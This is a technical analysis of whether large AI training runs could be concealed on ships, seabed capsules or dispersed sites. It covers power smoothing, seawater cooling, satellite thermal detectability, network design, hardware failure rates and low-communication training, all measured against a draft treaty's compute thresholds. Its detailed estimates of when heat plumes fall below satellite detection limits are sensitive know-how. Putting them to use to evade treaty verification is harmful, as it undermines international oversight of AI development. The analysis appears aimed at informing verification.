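AI training puts an unusual strain on any isolated power supply because the chips in a large run work in step. They draw close to full power while they calculate and much less while they wait for results from one another, and the cycle may repeat every few seconds or faster. Thousands of other customers and generators dilute these swings on a national grid, but on a ship the computers are almost the whole load. When demand drops suddenly, the generators speed up and the voltage and frequency drift. Large enough swings can trip safety systems or damage equipment.

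If a 100 MW load falls to 50 MW for one second and then returns to 100 MW for one second, a battery that holds the generators at a steady 75 MW has to absorb and then supply 25 MW. Each transfer is only about 7 kilowatt-hours, a tenth of what an electric car's battery holds, so the batteries need high power but little storage. A crash in a training run is more demanding because the whole load can vanish at once. Teague and colleagues cite a Meta run that stopped unexpectedly about every three hours. Engines can't shut down instantly, so something has to absorb their output for perhaps a minute.

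At Colossus 1, Cleanview identified 119 Tesla Megapacks, battery units about the size of a shipping container, and estimated their capacity at roughly 120 MW. Cleanview doesn't explain their purpose, which may include backup. At about 1 MW each, 25 would cover the swings in the example and 100 would cover a crash. The batteries in the uninterruptible power supplies counted earlier might do part of this work.

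A cheaper fix is to use software that makes the chips perform useless calculations while they wait, which keeps the load steady but burns extra fuel. The owner can also run more engines than the load requires, so that each handles a smaller change, or add a bank of resistors to dissipate surplus power.

Spare engines are necessary. The naval architect Mike Complita told MarineLink that floating data centers can't leave for a shipyard whenever something needs repair, so designers have to build in redundancy. A Khan-class powership has 21 to 24 engines and two steam turbines, averaging about 18 MW each. With engines of that size, a 100 MW site would need six to carry the load and a seventh as a spare.

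## Seawater cooling and the heat visible from above

A ship that generates its own power has to remove heat from its engines as well as from its data center. For the 100 MW ship described earlier, the total is about 208 MW of heat. The sea can absorb most of it without large equipment on deck, but warm water may collect at the surface, where a satellite might detect it.

### From the chip to the sea

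Most designs would cool their computers as the Stockton barge does, with a closed loop of coolant that carries heat from the racks to a heat exchanger. The exchanger is usually a stack of thin metal plates, with coolant on one side of each plate and seawater on the other.

Seawater can cool the coolant without refrigeration as long as the seawater is colder. Many liquid-cooled AI systems can use coolant at 30 to 45 °C, and few seas are warmer than 30 °C. The owner therefore doesn't need chillers (large refrigeration machines) or cooling towers (which shed heat by evaporating water), so the site lacks the equipment that analysts look for on land.

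The amount of seawater needed follows from a short formula:

flow = heat ÷ (heat capacity × temperature rise)

A cubic meter of seawater absorbs about 4 million joules for each degree it warms. A 150 MW site that warms the water by 10 °C therefore needs 150,000,000 ÷ (4,000,000 × 10) = 3.75 cubic meters a second. Limiting the rise to 5 °C would take twice as much water, and staying within the 2.2 °C limit expected at Stockton would take 17 cubic meters a second.

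Pumping this water takes little power. If pushing it through the pipes and heat exchangers requires as much pressure as lifting it 10 meters, the pumps for 3.75 cubic meters a second draw about half a megawatt, or 0.3% of the site's power.

### Intakes, fouling and corrosion

Getting clean water into the pipes is harder than pumping it. MarineLink describes cooling as the most critical and complex system on a floating data center. The intake has to keep out debris and draw water slowly enough for fish to swim away. At 0.15 meters per second, drawing in 3.75 cubic meters of water per second requires 25 square meters of open screen. The discharge also has to be far enough from the intake that the pumps don't draw the warm water back in.

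Bacteria, algae, barnacles and mussels settle on any surface in the sea and insulate it. This could be a particular problem for a capsule that sheds heat through its walls, as Subsea Cloud proposes. A 2 MW capsule the size of Highlander's in Hainan would have about 220 square meters of hull, so each square meter would have to shed 9 kW. Slime conducts heat about as well as still water, so a layer one millimeter thick would make the inside about 15 °C hotter. Designers can add fins to spread the heat over a larger area, but fins also collect growth.

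Salt water corrodes ordinary steel, so builders use titanium or copper-nickel alloys where it flows. The Stockton barge draws river water, so it is weak evidence about seawater corrosion. No operator is known to have published fouling or corrosion rates for a seawater-cooled data center. A ship's crew can clean one heat exchanger while the others run, but reaching those in a seabed capsule would require divers, a robot or a crane. Fouling would probably matter little over a run of a month or two, but it could limit a capsule meant to stay down for years.

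### The same heat released into air

A container on land has to release its heat into air, which absorbs about 1/3,300 as much heat as the same volume of seawater. For a temperature rise of 10 °C, the 1.24 MW container described earlier needs about 100 cubic meters of air a second, or 31 liters of seawater. A 150 MW site would need 12,500 cubic meters of air a second, which is why large sites on land need a large area of fans.

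Arizona State University's *Turning down the heat from data centers* (2026) describes the first study to compare air temperatures upwind and downwind of data centers. At four sites near Phoenix, air left the cooling equipment 14 to 25°F (8 to 14°C) warmer than its surroundings, Facilities Dive reports. Neighborhoods a third of a mile (500 meters) away were 1.3 to 4°F (0.7 to 2.2°C) warmer. An inspector near a suspect site could detect this warming with a thermometer, but a thermal satellite mainly measures surface temperature, not air temperature.

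### How much a seabed site warms the surface

At sea, the satellite measures the temperature of only the top fraction of a millimeter of water, because water blocks infrared radiation. An analyst would look for a sea-surface temperature anomaly, a difference between the measured temperature and the one expected at that place and time. Sun, wind, currents and rivers also cause such differences. Teague and colleagues put this natural variability at 0.3 to 0.5 °C in the steadier ocean basins, and treat a site as hidden if it warms the surface by less than 0.3 °C.

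They picture the water above the site as a slab that the current constantly replaces. The slab is as wide as the cluster and as deep as the heat mixes:

warming = heat ÷ (heat capacity × current speed × width × mixing depth)

A current of 0.17 meters per second (a third of a knot) keeps the warming to 0.3 °C at a 200 MW site 100 meters wide, if the heat stays in the top 10 meters. Coastal currents are usually faster. For calm water, Teague and colleagues assume a 150 MW site 300 meters wide in fresh water moving at only 0.005 meters per second. The surface then warms by 0.7 °C if the heat mixes through all 35 meters of depth, and by 2.4 °C if it stays in the top 10 meters, as it may in summer.

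The table includes their three results and shows how the answer changes with the assumptions.

| Case | Heat | Width | Mixing depth | Current | Surface warming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving water (Teague and colleagues) | 200 MW | 100 m | 10 m | 0.17 m/s | 0.3 °C |
| Faster current | 200 MW | 100 m | 10 m | 0.5 m/s | 0.1 °C |
| Slower current | 200 MW | 100 m | 10 m | 0.05 m/s | 1.0 °C |
| Thinner warm layer | 200 MW | 100 m | 3 m | 0.17 m/s | 1.0 °C |
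| Heat mixed to the seabed | 200 MW | 100 m | 35 m | 0.17 m/s | 0.08 °C |
| 2026 chips | 60 MW | 100 m | 10 m | 0.17 m/s | 0.09 °C |
| Calm, mixed to the seabed (Teague and colleagues) | 150 MW | 300 m | 35 m | 0.005 m/s | 0.7 °C |
| Calm, summer (Teague and colleagues) | 150 MW | 300 m | 10 m | 0.005 m/s | 2.4 °C |
| Slightly less calm, summer | 150 MW | 300 m | 10 m | 0.02 m/s | 0.6 °C |

Current and mixing depth matter most, and both change with the weather and the tide. The current may almost stop when the tide turns, and in half an hour 200 MW would then warm the top 10 meters of water over the most compact layout (1.7 hectares) by about 0.5 °C. A satellite passing then might detect a site that was hidden an hour earlier.

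The formula is less reliable in calm water. For the compact 200 MW cluster, it gives nearly 10 °C of warming, but the heated water would float and spread sideways long before it got that hot. Surface heat loss gives a better check for an enclosed bay, where most of the heat can leave only through the surface. A water surface loses roughly 25 to 50 watts per square meter for each degree of warming, so a steady 150 MW would keep 3 to 6 square kilometers about 1 °C warmer than normal. Because that area is so large, a sheltered bay or lake looks like a poor place to hide a site of this size.

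In deeper water, the heat may not reach the surface. In summer, a warm layer often lies on top of much colder water. Warm water released at 35 meters mixes with the cold water as it rises, and it can stop rising once it is as dense as the layer above. Teague and colleagues' summer figure assumes that all the heat ends up in the top 10 meters, so it may be too high for a deep site.

Their 0.3 °C limit is also uncertain because it comes from variability across ocean basins, while an analyst would compare neighboring patches of water in one image. Those patches may differ by less or, near a river mouth, by much more. The analyst could also average many images to reduce random variation while keeping the signal from a fixed heat source. Averaging 25 clear images would cut random variation of 0.4 °C to 0.08 °C. But if half the images are cloudy, the two current Landsat satellites would need about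 400 days to collect 25 clear ones, and a shifting current would blur the plume in the average. Averaging might therefore expose a permanent site but not a single month-long run.

Teague and colleagues cite a 2006 study that used satellites to follow warm water from South Korea's Younggwang nuclear plant for up to 100 kilometers. The plant's 5,900 MW figure is almost certainly its electrical output, and a nuclear plant releases about two units of heat for each unit of electricity. Younggwang would therefore have put nearly 12,000 MW of heat into the sea, 60 to 80 times as much as a seabed cluster of 150 to 200 MW. It also released the water from one point at the surface, so its plume is poor evidence that a satellite could find a cluster whose heat comes from dozens of capsules 35 meters down.

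### A ship's warm water and hot exhaust

A ship is easier to detect because it discharges close to the surface, where warm water tends to float in a thin layer. A ship that generates 100 MW for its computers puts roughly 150 MW of heat into the sea. This includes the 100 MW used by the computers and about half of the engines' 108 MW of waste heat, which leaves through their cooling water. Most of the engines' remaining heat leaves through the exhaust.

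If a ship is moored in a current of 0.2 meters per second and its discharge spreads into a layer 30 meters wide and 2 meters deep, the slab formula gives a warming of about 3.1 °C. With a layer 5 meters deep, the warming would be 1.3 °C, still well above natural variability. For the Stockton barge's 7 MW of heat, the formula gives only 0.15 °C under the original assumptions. This is consistent with MarineLink's report that studies of the barge, which it doesn't name, found negligible temperature changes a short distance from the hull.

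Moving the ship spreads the heat over much more water. At 10 knots, the same 150 MW would warm a wake 30 meters wide and 5 meters deep by about 0.05 °C. A ship that drifts with the current spreads the heat less because it stays longer in the water it has already warmed.

The exhaust is much hotter than the plume. It leaves large engines at roughly 350 °C, though heat-recovery equipment can cool it considerably. The gas is hard to image through the atmosphere, but it heats the funnel. The deck above the engine room and the air from its vents may also be warm. These are easier to pick out at night because the sun no longer heats the rest of the ship.

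Satellites can also detect nitrogen oxides in exhaust. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026) shows that NASA's TEMPO instrument can do so for the Southaven plant that powers Colossus 2. TEMPO observes the contiguous United States every hour, but each pixel covers 2 by 4.5 kilometers. Colossus 2's load was nearly 1 GW, about ten times that of the ship in this example. A smaller source would be harder to separate from other ship traffic, which emits the same gases.

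### What thermal satellites can resolve

A satellite records one average value for each pixel, so a plume narrower than the pixel looks cooler than it is. If the moored ship's plume crosses the full length of a 100-meter pixel, it fills 30% of the pixel's area, and the pixel appears 0.9 °C warmer than its neighbors instead of 3.1 °C. In a 750-meter pixel, the plume fills 4% and the difference falls to about 0.1 °C.

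The table applies this to the ship's plume and to a seabed site's plume, which is 100 meters wide and 0.3 °C warmer than the surrounding water. Wavelengths are in micrometers (µm), or thousandths of a millimeter.

| Sensor | Thermal pixel | Waveband | Revisit | Seabed plume in one pixel | Ship's plume in one pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landsat 8 and 9 | 100 m | About 11 and 12 µm | 16 days each, 8 together | 0.3 °C | 0.9 °C |
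| VIIRS | 750 m | Includes 11 and 12 µm | About twice a day per satellite | 0.04 °C | 0.1 °C |
| MODIS and Sentinel-3 | 1 km | Include 11 and 12 µm | About daily or better | 0.03 °C | 0.09 °C |
| HotSat-2 | 3.5 m | 3.7–5 µm | On request | 0.3 °C | 3.1 °C |

VIIRS, an instrument on American weather satellites, takes frequent images that suit the square kilometers of warm water expected in an enclosed bay, but not a narrow plume. Landsat is the best free source for a plume near the coast. The US Geological Survey supplies Landsat's temperature data on a 30-meter grid, but the sensor measures at 100 meters, so the finer grid adds no detail (*HeatCast*, 2026). Each Landsat satellite passes over the same place only every 16 days (*HeatMat*, 2026), and Landsat doesn't routinely image the open ocean.

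HotSat-2, a satellite operated by the British company SatVu, takes much sharper thermal images than Landsat and Europe's public satellites. SatVu's chief executive says in The National's *Heat-tracking satellite can see inside conflict zone buildings* (2026) that it can pick out a vehicle, while those satellites can pick out a building. SatVu launched HotSat-2 in March 2026 and began commercial service that June, according to SatNews' *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite* (2026).

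Teague and colleagues doubt that HotSat-2 closes the gap, because of its waveband. Scientists measure the sea's absolute temperature by comparing readings near 11 and 12 µm to correct for water vapor in the air, and HotSat-2 cannot take that pair of readings. This makes it a poor choice for climate records, but an analyst looking for a plume only needs to know whether one patch of water is warmer than the next. Both patches lie under nearly the same air, so much of the error cancels. Whether HotSat-2 can detect a difference of 1 to 3 °C depends on its sensitivity and on reflected sunlight, which is strong in this waveband by day. There is no known published test on a ship's cooling water.

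The same waveband makes hot machinery easier to find, because hotter objects give off more of their radiation at shorter wavelengths. Metal at 350 °C radiates about 800 times as much as the same area of sea at 15 °C when measured at 4 µm, but only 13 times as much at 11 µm. If the ship's funnels expose 4 square meters of metal at 350 °C, they would raise the apparent temperature of a Landsat pixel by about 0.3 °C at most, but they would stand out clearly in a HotSat-2 image. The 120-meter ship that Mitsui and Kinetics plan to convert would cover about 200 HotSat-2 pixels and a quarter of a Landsat pixel.

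The National reports that SatVu's thermal images of Yongbyon, a North Korean nuclear research center, showed increased activity as river water cooled the reactors. HotSat-2 also imaged a Cuban refinery two days before the government announced its first products from domestic crude, according to SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026). Both accounts come from SatVu, which already knew where to point the camera. A sensor this detailed covers a small area in each image, so it is better for checking a suspect ship than for searching an ocean.

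Thermal satellite coverage should improve. Payload's *SatVu Positions Thermal Imaging as the Missing EO Layer* reports that SatVu plans ten satellites and up to 20 visits a day to the same place. *Hydrosat Advances Sovereign Thermal Imaging Offering with Complementary Nyktòs and Osiris Programs* (Faleti, 2026) reports that Hydrosat, another thermal-imaging company, is planning high-resolution satellites for government surveillance. The National reports that the United States is thought to have powerful thermal satellites whose images it shares only with close allies. Estimates based on public sensors may therefore understate what a government can detect.

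### Thermal searches on land

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists infrared images among the ways to find hidden data centers, especially when combined with inspections of suspect sites. No known published study has tested how well they work in a search, though one recent result might seem very promising. *The data heat island effect* (Marinoni, Cambria and colleagues, 2026) compares satellite temperatures before and after data centers began operating, using MODIS data from 2004 to 2024 and sites outside dense cities. It reports that the land surface warmed by 2 °C on average and that the effect extended up to 10 kilometers.

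The writer Andy Masley argues that the study mostly measured buildings, not waste heat. On a sunny day, roofs and pavement can be 20 °C hotter than grass. If they cover a tenth of a 500-meter pixel, its average rises by 2 °C whether or not any servers are running. He also calculates that a 100 MW data center would warm the ground within 1.6 kilometers by only 0.02 to 0.05 °C, or 1 to 3% of the 1.5 °C the study reports at that distance.

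Masley's arithmetic is persuasive, and the study didn't compare data centers with other new buildings. He admits he can't explain why the warming appears suddenly when the sites open, although the recorded opening dates may be imprecise. If he is right, the study's result is little help in finding a container in an existing yard, because the container adds almost no new roof or pavement.

The container's coolers would still be warm. If a 1.24 MW container had 50 square meters of coolers running 10 °C above their surroundings, they would raise the average temperature of a Landsat pixel by only 0.05 °C. In a HotSat-2 image, they would fill about four pixels and might look much like the refrigeration equipment on a supermarket roof.

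## Running one large training job afloat or under water

A ship or a group of seabed capsules could power and cool 100,000 H100s. For one large training job, the chips also have to work as a single machine for weeks, which requires a dense network and a way to cope with frequent hardware failures. Technicians can replace broken parts on a ship much as they would on land, but they can't reach the parts in a sealed capsule until a crew raises it.

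### Why the chips have to stay in step

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, in many small steps. The largest model in Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) has 405 billion parameters. At two bytes each, the parameters fill 810 gigabytes, ten times the memory of one H100, so Meta spread each working copy of the model over 128 chips and ran 128 copies at once, using 16,384 chips in total.

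The eight chips in each server split individual calculations and constantly exchange partial results. Groups of servers handle successive layers of the model, each passing its results to the next. Each copy of the model works on different text. At the end of a step, the copies combine their gradients (the corrections each has calculated) so that they stay identical. At the speed Meta reports, a step took about six seconds. No chip could get far ahead of the slowest one, so one faulty chip could hold up all the others.

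Servers exchange data through the leaf switches they plug into, and spine switches connect the leaf switches to one another. Teague and colleagues cite a design for 8,192 chips with 256 leaf switches and 36 spine switches. They expect 100,000 chips to need hundreds of leaf switches and dozens of spine switches, but scaling up the cited design in proportion gives about 3,100 leaf switches and 440 spine switches.

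*Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that OpenAI and Microsoft use in their largest training clusters. It splits each chip's connection across four or eight parallel networks. With eight, it can link 131,072 chips through two layers of switches, using three-fifths as many switches as a conventional three-layer design.

Copper cables are the cheapest and most reliable, but Teague and colleagues put their reach at only about 3 meters. *AI Rack Tutorial* (2025), from the chip designers' conference Hot Chips, gives about 1 meter at higher speeds. Longer links use optical fiber, with a transceiver at each end to convert electrical signals into light and back. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, the cheaper multimode transceivers reach about 50 meters. Single-mode transceivers reach 500 meters to 2 kilometers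 and can cost 2.5 times as much.

### Fitting the network into hulls and capsules

Steel bulkheads divide a ship's hull into watertight compartments. Network cables have to pass through sealed openings in the bulkheads or take a longer route over them. In the 120-meter ship that Mitsui and Kinetics plan to convert, a cable from switches amidships to either end would run 60 meters before any detours. Multimode fiber would not reach some of the racks, so the owner would have to pay for single-mode fiber. A car carrier's long open decks would be easier to wire.

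At 150 MW, the cluster would need three ships of the Mitsui type. Ships moored side by side could divide one training job in the same way that Meta divided one among 98,000 H100s in four nearby buildings. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that signals between buildings took 30 times as long as signals within a rack, so Meta kept tightly linked chips in the same building and sent only gradients between buildings.

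A group of 75 to 100 capsules would be roughly 130 to 300 meters across, so many of its cables would need single-mode fiber. The extra distance would hardly slow the training run, because light takes only about 1.5 microseconds to travel 300 meters through fiber, and the Llama 3 network already had delays of tens of microseconds.

Getting the fibers through the pressure hulls is harder, because every opening is a possible leak. Giving each of the 1,300 H100s in a 2 MW capsule its own link to the outside would take about 1,300 fiber pairs. But one capsule can hold ten copies of a model like Llama 3, so only gradients would have to leave the capsule. Each capsule would then send about 3.2 terabytes per step, which 32 fiber pairs at 400 gigabits a second could carry in two seconds. A model ten times larger would need ten times as many pairs to send its gradients in the same time. Teague and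 colleagues also conclude that a determined state could build the network, and that maintaining it would be the main difficulty.

### How often something breaks

The Llama 3 run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Faulty chips caused 148 of them, chip memory 72, and network switches or cables 35. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have 47 interruptions a day, or about one every half hour.

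More recent figures vary widely around that estimate. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers a South Korean cluster of 504 newer B200 chips, and Salpekar and colleagues give figures for a later Meta run on about 32,000 chips. The table scales each figure to 100,000 chips, assuming eight chips per server.

| Source | Failures | Per 1,000 chips per day | Interval at 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
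| Llama 3, 16,384 chips | 419 in 54 days | 0.47 | 30 minutes |
| Salpekar and colleagues, 32,000 chips | 2.3 per 1,000 servers per day | 0.29 | 50 minutes |
| Lablup, 504 chips | 17 in 55 days | 0.61 | 23 minutes |
| Salpekar and colleagues, own figure for 100,000 chips | – | 0.80 | 18 minutes |

The two Meta figures from 2026 show how crude linear scaling is. Scaling up the 32,000-chip run gives a failure every 50 minutes, but Salpekar and colleagues put the interval at 18 minutes and don't explain the difference. One problem is that a few bad machines can cause much of the trouble. At Lablup's site, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators left a server out of a job. Error rates also differ between chip models. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that memory errors are about three times as frequent on the H100 as on its predecessor, the A100.

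Each failure also wastes more time in a larger cluster. After a failure, a conventional run stops and restarts every chip from the last saved state. Even so, more than 90% of the time in Llama 3's run still went to useful training. At 100,000 chips, a restart takes up to 10 minutes, so a failure every 18 minutes would leave only 44% of the time for training.

### Training through failures

Meta's solution is to divide the cluster into 12 groups of 8,192 chips, each with its own copy of the model. When a chip fails, only its group stops to find a replacement and restart, while the other 11 continue. Engineers tested this on the 98,000-chip cluster by shutting down one group. The whole run stalled for a total of about three minutes. Stalls of that length would raise useful training time to 80% if failures occurred every 18 minutes. Meta ran the full-scale test only once, and briefly. It checked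 the effect on model quality with 256 chips and found no significant loss.

OpenAI and Microsoft have made their network tolerate broken links. Their software spreads each chip's traffic over many paths and stops using a failed path within tens of microseconds. Araujo and colleagues say that operators can largely ignore failures between leaf and spine switches. During a 50,000-chip run, a faulty transceiver on a leaf switch repeatedly cut four links. The run slowed by about 25% for a minute and then recovered. But if the transceiver on a server's network card cuts out, the card loses all its links at once and the run can't continue through the fault. The team describes such events as rare.

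These methods keep a run going without the broken part, but someone still has to remove it eventually. A small crew could keep up with this work on a ship. At the failure rate of Meta's 32,000-chip run, a run on 100,000 chips would have about 29 interruptions a day. Hardware caused 78% of the interruptions in Meta's run. If each hardware interruption took one technician two hours, four technicians on 12-hour shifts could handle them. Even the smallest class of powership has berths for 20 people. The ship would also have to carry replacement servers, because some parts need repair by the manufacturer.

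### What spare capacity would cost

The crew has to install a capsule's spares before sealing it. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2 to 5% a month at IBM's AI clusters. That is a reasonable range for a capsule if it refers to servers lost for good. Assuming that every hardware fault in the Llama 3 run permanently removed a different server gives a rate of 9% a month, which is pessimistic because many faults clear after a restart.

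The table shows how many extra H100s an owner would need at the start to still have 100,000 working at the end. It assumes spares fail as often as other chips and uses a price of $30,000 per H100, excluding servers, network and capsules.

| Time without repair | 2% lost per month | 5% lost per month | 9% lost per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2,000 ($60 million) | 5,300 ($160 million) | 9,900 ($300 million) |
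| 6 months | 13,000 ($390 million) | 36,000 ($1.1 billion) | 76,000 ($2.3 billion) |
| 12 months | 27,000 ($820 million) | 85,000 ($2.6 billion) | 210,000 ($6.3 billion) |

For a single month-long run, the owner could do without spares and let the cluster shrink as chips fail. A 29-day run that gradually lost 5% of its chips would finish less than a day late, if the software could keep redistributing the work. Chip losses become severe only if the owner wants to use the same capsules for a year or more.

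Failures would also be uneven across capsules. At 5% a month, a capsule with 167 servers would lose about eight on average, but roughly one capsule in 100 would lose more than 15 by chance alone. A broken pump or transformer could disable a whole capsule, including its spares, so the run would need spare capacity in other capsules.

The owner could remove many weak parts by running the servers hard on land first. The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) reports that operators of a cluster of thousands of chips cut its daily hardware failure rate from 2% to 0.1%, mainly by fixing recurring faults and excluding bad machines. But 0.1% a day is still 3% a month, within IBM's range. Testing one capsule at a time could also miss problems that appear only in the full cluster. Lablup describes a storage bottleneck that appeared with 60 servers but not in tests with two to four.

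### Why nitrogen may not protect the links

Teague and colleagues think the nitrogen that may have protected Microsoft's underwater servers would not prevent optical faults, arguably the most severe reliability problem. Technicians often fix these faults by unplugging a transceiver and plugging it back in, or by cleaning dust off a fiber. *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (2025) lists similar remedies for network faults: restarting the network card, restarting its port, or replacing or cleaning the transceiver. Operators can restart the card or port through the cable from shore, but replacing or cleaning the transceiver requires physical access.

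Published failure counts suggest that optics are a smaller problem than Teague and colleagues imply. *SHIFT* (2025) cites data from the Chinese company Alibaba, which attributed 6.7% of training failures to optics and 9.1% to network cards. Switches and cables caused 8% of interruptions in the Llama 3 run and 5% in Meta's later run. But these counts probably miss many brief faults that slow a run without stopping it.

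Estimates of how often links fail differ even more. *MCCL* (2026) cites a calculation that if each link lasted five years on average, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have its first failure in under half an hour. That implies about 1,600 failures in a 29-day run. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* reports that Alibaba measured a monthly failure rate of 0.057% for links between servers and leaf switches, or 57 failures a month for 100,000 links. Alibaba's figure is better evidence because the five-year lifetime is an assumption, but it covers only one company's network.

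Sealing a capsule might also make its optical links more reliable. *VCSEL-based CPO for Scale-Up in A.I. Datacenter. Status and Perspectives* (2026) explains that dust in the light path can interrupt a link. A capsule that workers load in a clean room and never reopen should collect little new dust. Araujo and colleagues also say that technicians inevitably knock neighboring cables while fixing one, which would not happen in a sealed capsule. However, towing and lowering the capsule could loosen connectors after the last inspection, and a liquid-filled capsule would need optics that keep the liquid out of the light path.

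Co-packaged optics, a newer design, may suit capsules better than plug-in transceivers. They put the optical parts in the same package as the chip. The same paper reports that Meta found links with this design ran about five times as long between failures. The main drawback is that technicians can't replace the optics separately, which matters little in a capsule that nobody can open.

### Motion, vibration and salt

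A crew can reach hardware on a ship, but that hardware is exposed to conditions that a capsule on the seabed avoids. Rolling is probably the easiest of these to handle. When a ship rolls by 10 degrees, gravity pulls each rack sideways with about 17% of its weight, which strong bolts can resist. Closed cooling loops don't slosh because they are full of liquid, but open tanks of immersion coolant could spill.

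Constant engine vibration could loosen plugs and transceivers over time. Putting the generators on a separate powership would keep most of that vibration away from the computers.

Salt and damp air corrode connectors and circuit boards. Liquid cooling reduces this risk because it carries most of the heat away through pipes, so the hall can be sealed and recirculate its air, taking in only a little filtered, dried air for the crew. Coolant at 30 °C or more is also usually too warm for moisture to condense on the pipes.

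Samsung Heavy Industries and the server maker Supermicro have agreed to test whether AI servers can withstand vibration, tilt, salt and humidity for several years. The companies therefore regarded this as an open question in 2026. Tom's Hardware reports that Supermicro will check how servers run in river and marine conditions, while Samsung works on keeping the platform steady and sealing out salt and moisture. The NYK group's trial at Yokohama also covers salt and vibration, but on a small installation at a sheltered pier.

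Navies have operated computers at sea for decades, often in shock-mounted cabinets, so motion alone is unlikely to rule out a floating cluster. But a large training cluster has to keep tens of thousands of optical links working at once, which a warship's computers do not. These problems look manageable on a ship moored in sheltered water, and a training run of a month or two leaves little time for corrosion. Keeping the cluster running would be much harder on an unsheltered ship in winter storms.

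### Is repair the binding constraint?

Teague and colleagues conclude that hands-on maintenance is the greatest obstacle to frontier-scale training under water. They think a state could use redundant links and spare chips to compensate, but only with a severe delay. They note that nobody yet has a reliable way to repair hardware in a capsule while the capsule keeps running.

A robot inside the capsule could in principle replace servers or transceivers, but it would need space to move, a stock of parts and the skill to work among dense cables. It might also break down, and nobody could reach it to repair it. Fault-tolerant training is a stronger reply because companies already use parts of it at scale. At the loss rates above, a month-long run would finish only slightly late, so the severe delay Teague and colleagues expect seems unlikely for a single run.

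That conclusion holds only if failures can accumulate for weeks without causing new problems. The Meta and OpenAI clusters had technicians, and OpenAI checks that every network port works before a large run begins. *ACOS* (2026) proposes optical switches that would let a cluster route around faulty chips. It estimates that 32,768 chips could still form a fault-free network 98.9% of the time, but only if no more than 0.1% of the chips are faulty, a limit that a capsule could exceed within days.

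Parts that slow down could be worse than parts that fail completely. Lablup cites a study of large clusters in which 59% of jobs on 512 to 1,024 chips had such slow parts, and those jobs took about 35% longer on average. Operators on shore could switch a slow server off once they found it. Meta's diagnostic tool identified the right server in 97.8% of about 1,500 tests in which a deliberate fault made a run hang, but its engineers took between several hours and several days to trace silent errors in calculations. Automatic recovery isn't fully dependable either. Only four of the 12 series of automatic restarts at Lablup's site succeeded. People would still have to supervise the run, but they could do most of this work without touching the hardware.

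A single 2 MW capsule would avoid most of these difficulties. It would need three weeks to reach the draft treaty's ban threshold. In that time it would have about 14 interruptions at the Llama 3 rate, and it would lose only two to six of its 167 servers at IBM's rates.

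## Splitting training across many small or moving sites

A single container or capsule is too small for frontier-scale training, but an owner could try to spread one run over many of them. Conventional training makes this hard because the copies of the model must exchange gradients at every step, or every few seconds. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) this way would take about 5,000 years over typical home connections, which upload 60 megabits per second. Low-communication training methods let each site train longer between exchanges and send smaller updates.

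### How DiLoCo works

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, introduced the method that most later ones build on. The name is short for Distributed Low-Communication. Every site starts with an identical copy of the model and its own share of the training text. The sites then repeat the same round many times:

1. Each site trains its copy for a set number of steps, such as 500, without contacting the others. It uses a standard optimizer, which is a rule for turning gradients into changes to the parameters.
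2. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the ones it had at the start of the round.
3. The sites average these differences.
4. A second, "outer" optimizer uses the average to update the shared model. This optimizer has momentum, so it also keeps moving partly in the direction of earlier updates.
5. Each site replaces its copy with the updated shared model.

Suppose one parameter starts at 1.00, and two sites change it to 0.90 and 0.96. The decreases are 0.10 and 0.04, which average 0.07, so simple averaging would set the parameter to 0.93. The outer optimizer moves it further if earlier rounds moved it in the same direction. Douillard and colleagues found that simple averaging gave much worse models.

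In their main experiment, eight sites trained a model with 150 million parameters and exchanged updates every 500 steps. The model predicted text slightly better than one trained conventionally with the same computation and data. Exchanging updates every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 worsened perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by only 2.9%. But their largest model had 400 million parameters, about a thousandth as many as the largest Llama 3 model. Later runs with bigger models have exchanged updates much more often.

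### Smaller updates and sites that drop out

*Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) divides the model into fragments and sends one at a time while training continues. It also shrinks the updates by storing each value in 4 bits instead of 32. Epoch AI estimates that together these methods need about 100 times less bandwidth than conventional training.

SparseLoCo, another variant, sends only the largest changes. It picks 64 values from every block of 4,096 and sends each as a 2-bit number plus 12 bits for its position. That averages 0.22 bits per parameter, 146 times less than sending every value at 32 bits. Each site saves whatever it didn't send and adds it to later updates, so it eventually sends the small changes too.

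In all these versions, a slow or broken site can still delay the rest. Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) removes that problem with a central server that combines whatever updates have arrived without waiting for the rest. A site that drops out can catch up when it returns. With eight groups of chips, the method matched conventional training on models of up to 9 billion parameters. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips with frequent failures, it kept 88% of computing time useful, compared with 58% for conventional training that can continue on fewer chips. The real experiments used only thousands of chips.

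This helps sites that move or have unreliable power. When a lone container moves, its training run stops, but in a group of ten the other nine could continue. Google also trained a 2-billion-parameter model on four permanent groups, joined at times by up to 12 more. Training took 38% less time than with the four alone, with no clear loss of quality.

### The largest runs so far

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest well-documented training run over ordinary internet connections. The run trained a 72-billion-parameter model on 1.1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Up to 20 sites took part at a time. Most had eight NVIDIA B200 chips, or about 18 H100-equivalents, just above the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents for unmonitored clusters.

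Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the run used roughly 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, half the treaty's ban threshold. Its reported batch sizes imply that it took about 80 days. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama-2-70B, but did worse than Llama on some other tests. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so the result shows that the method works at a useful size but doesn't show that it can produce frontier models.

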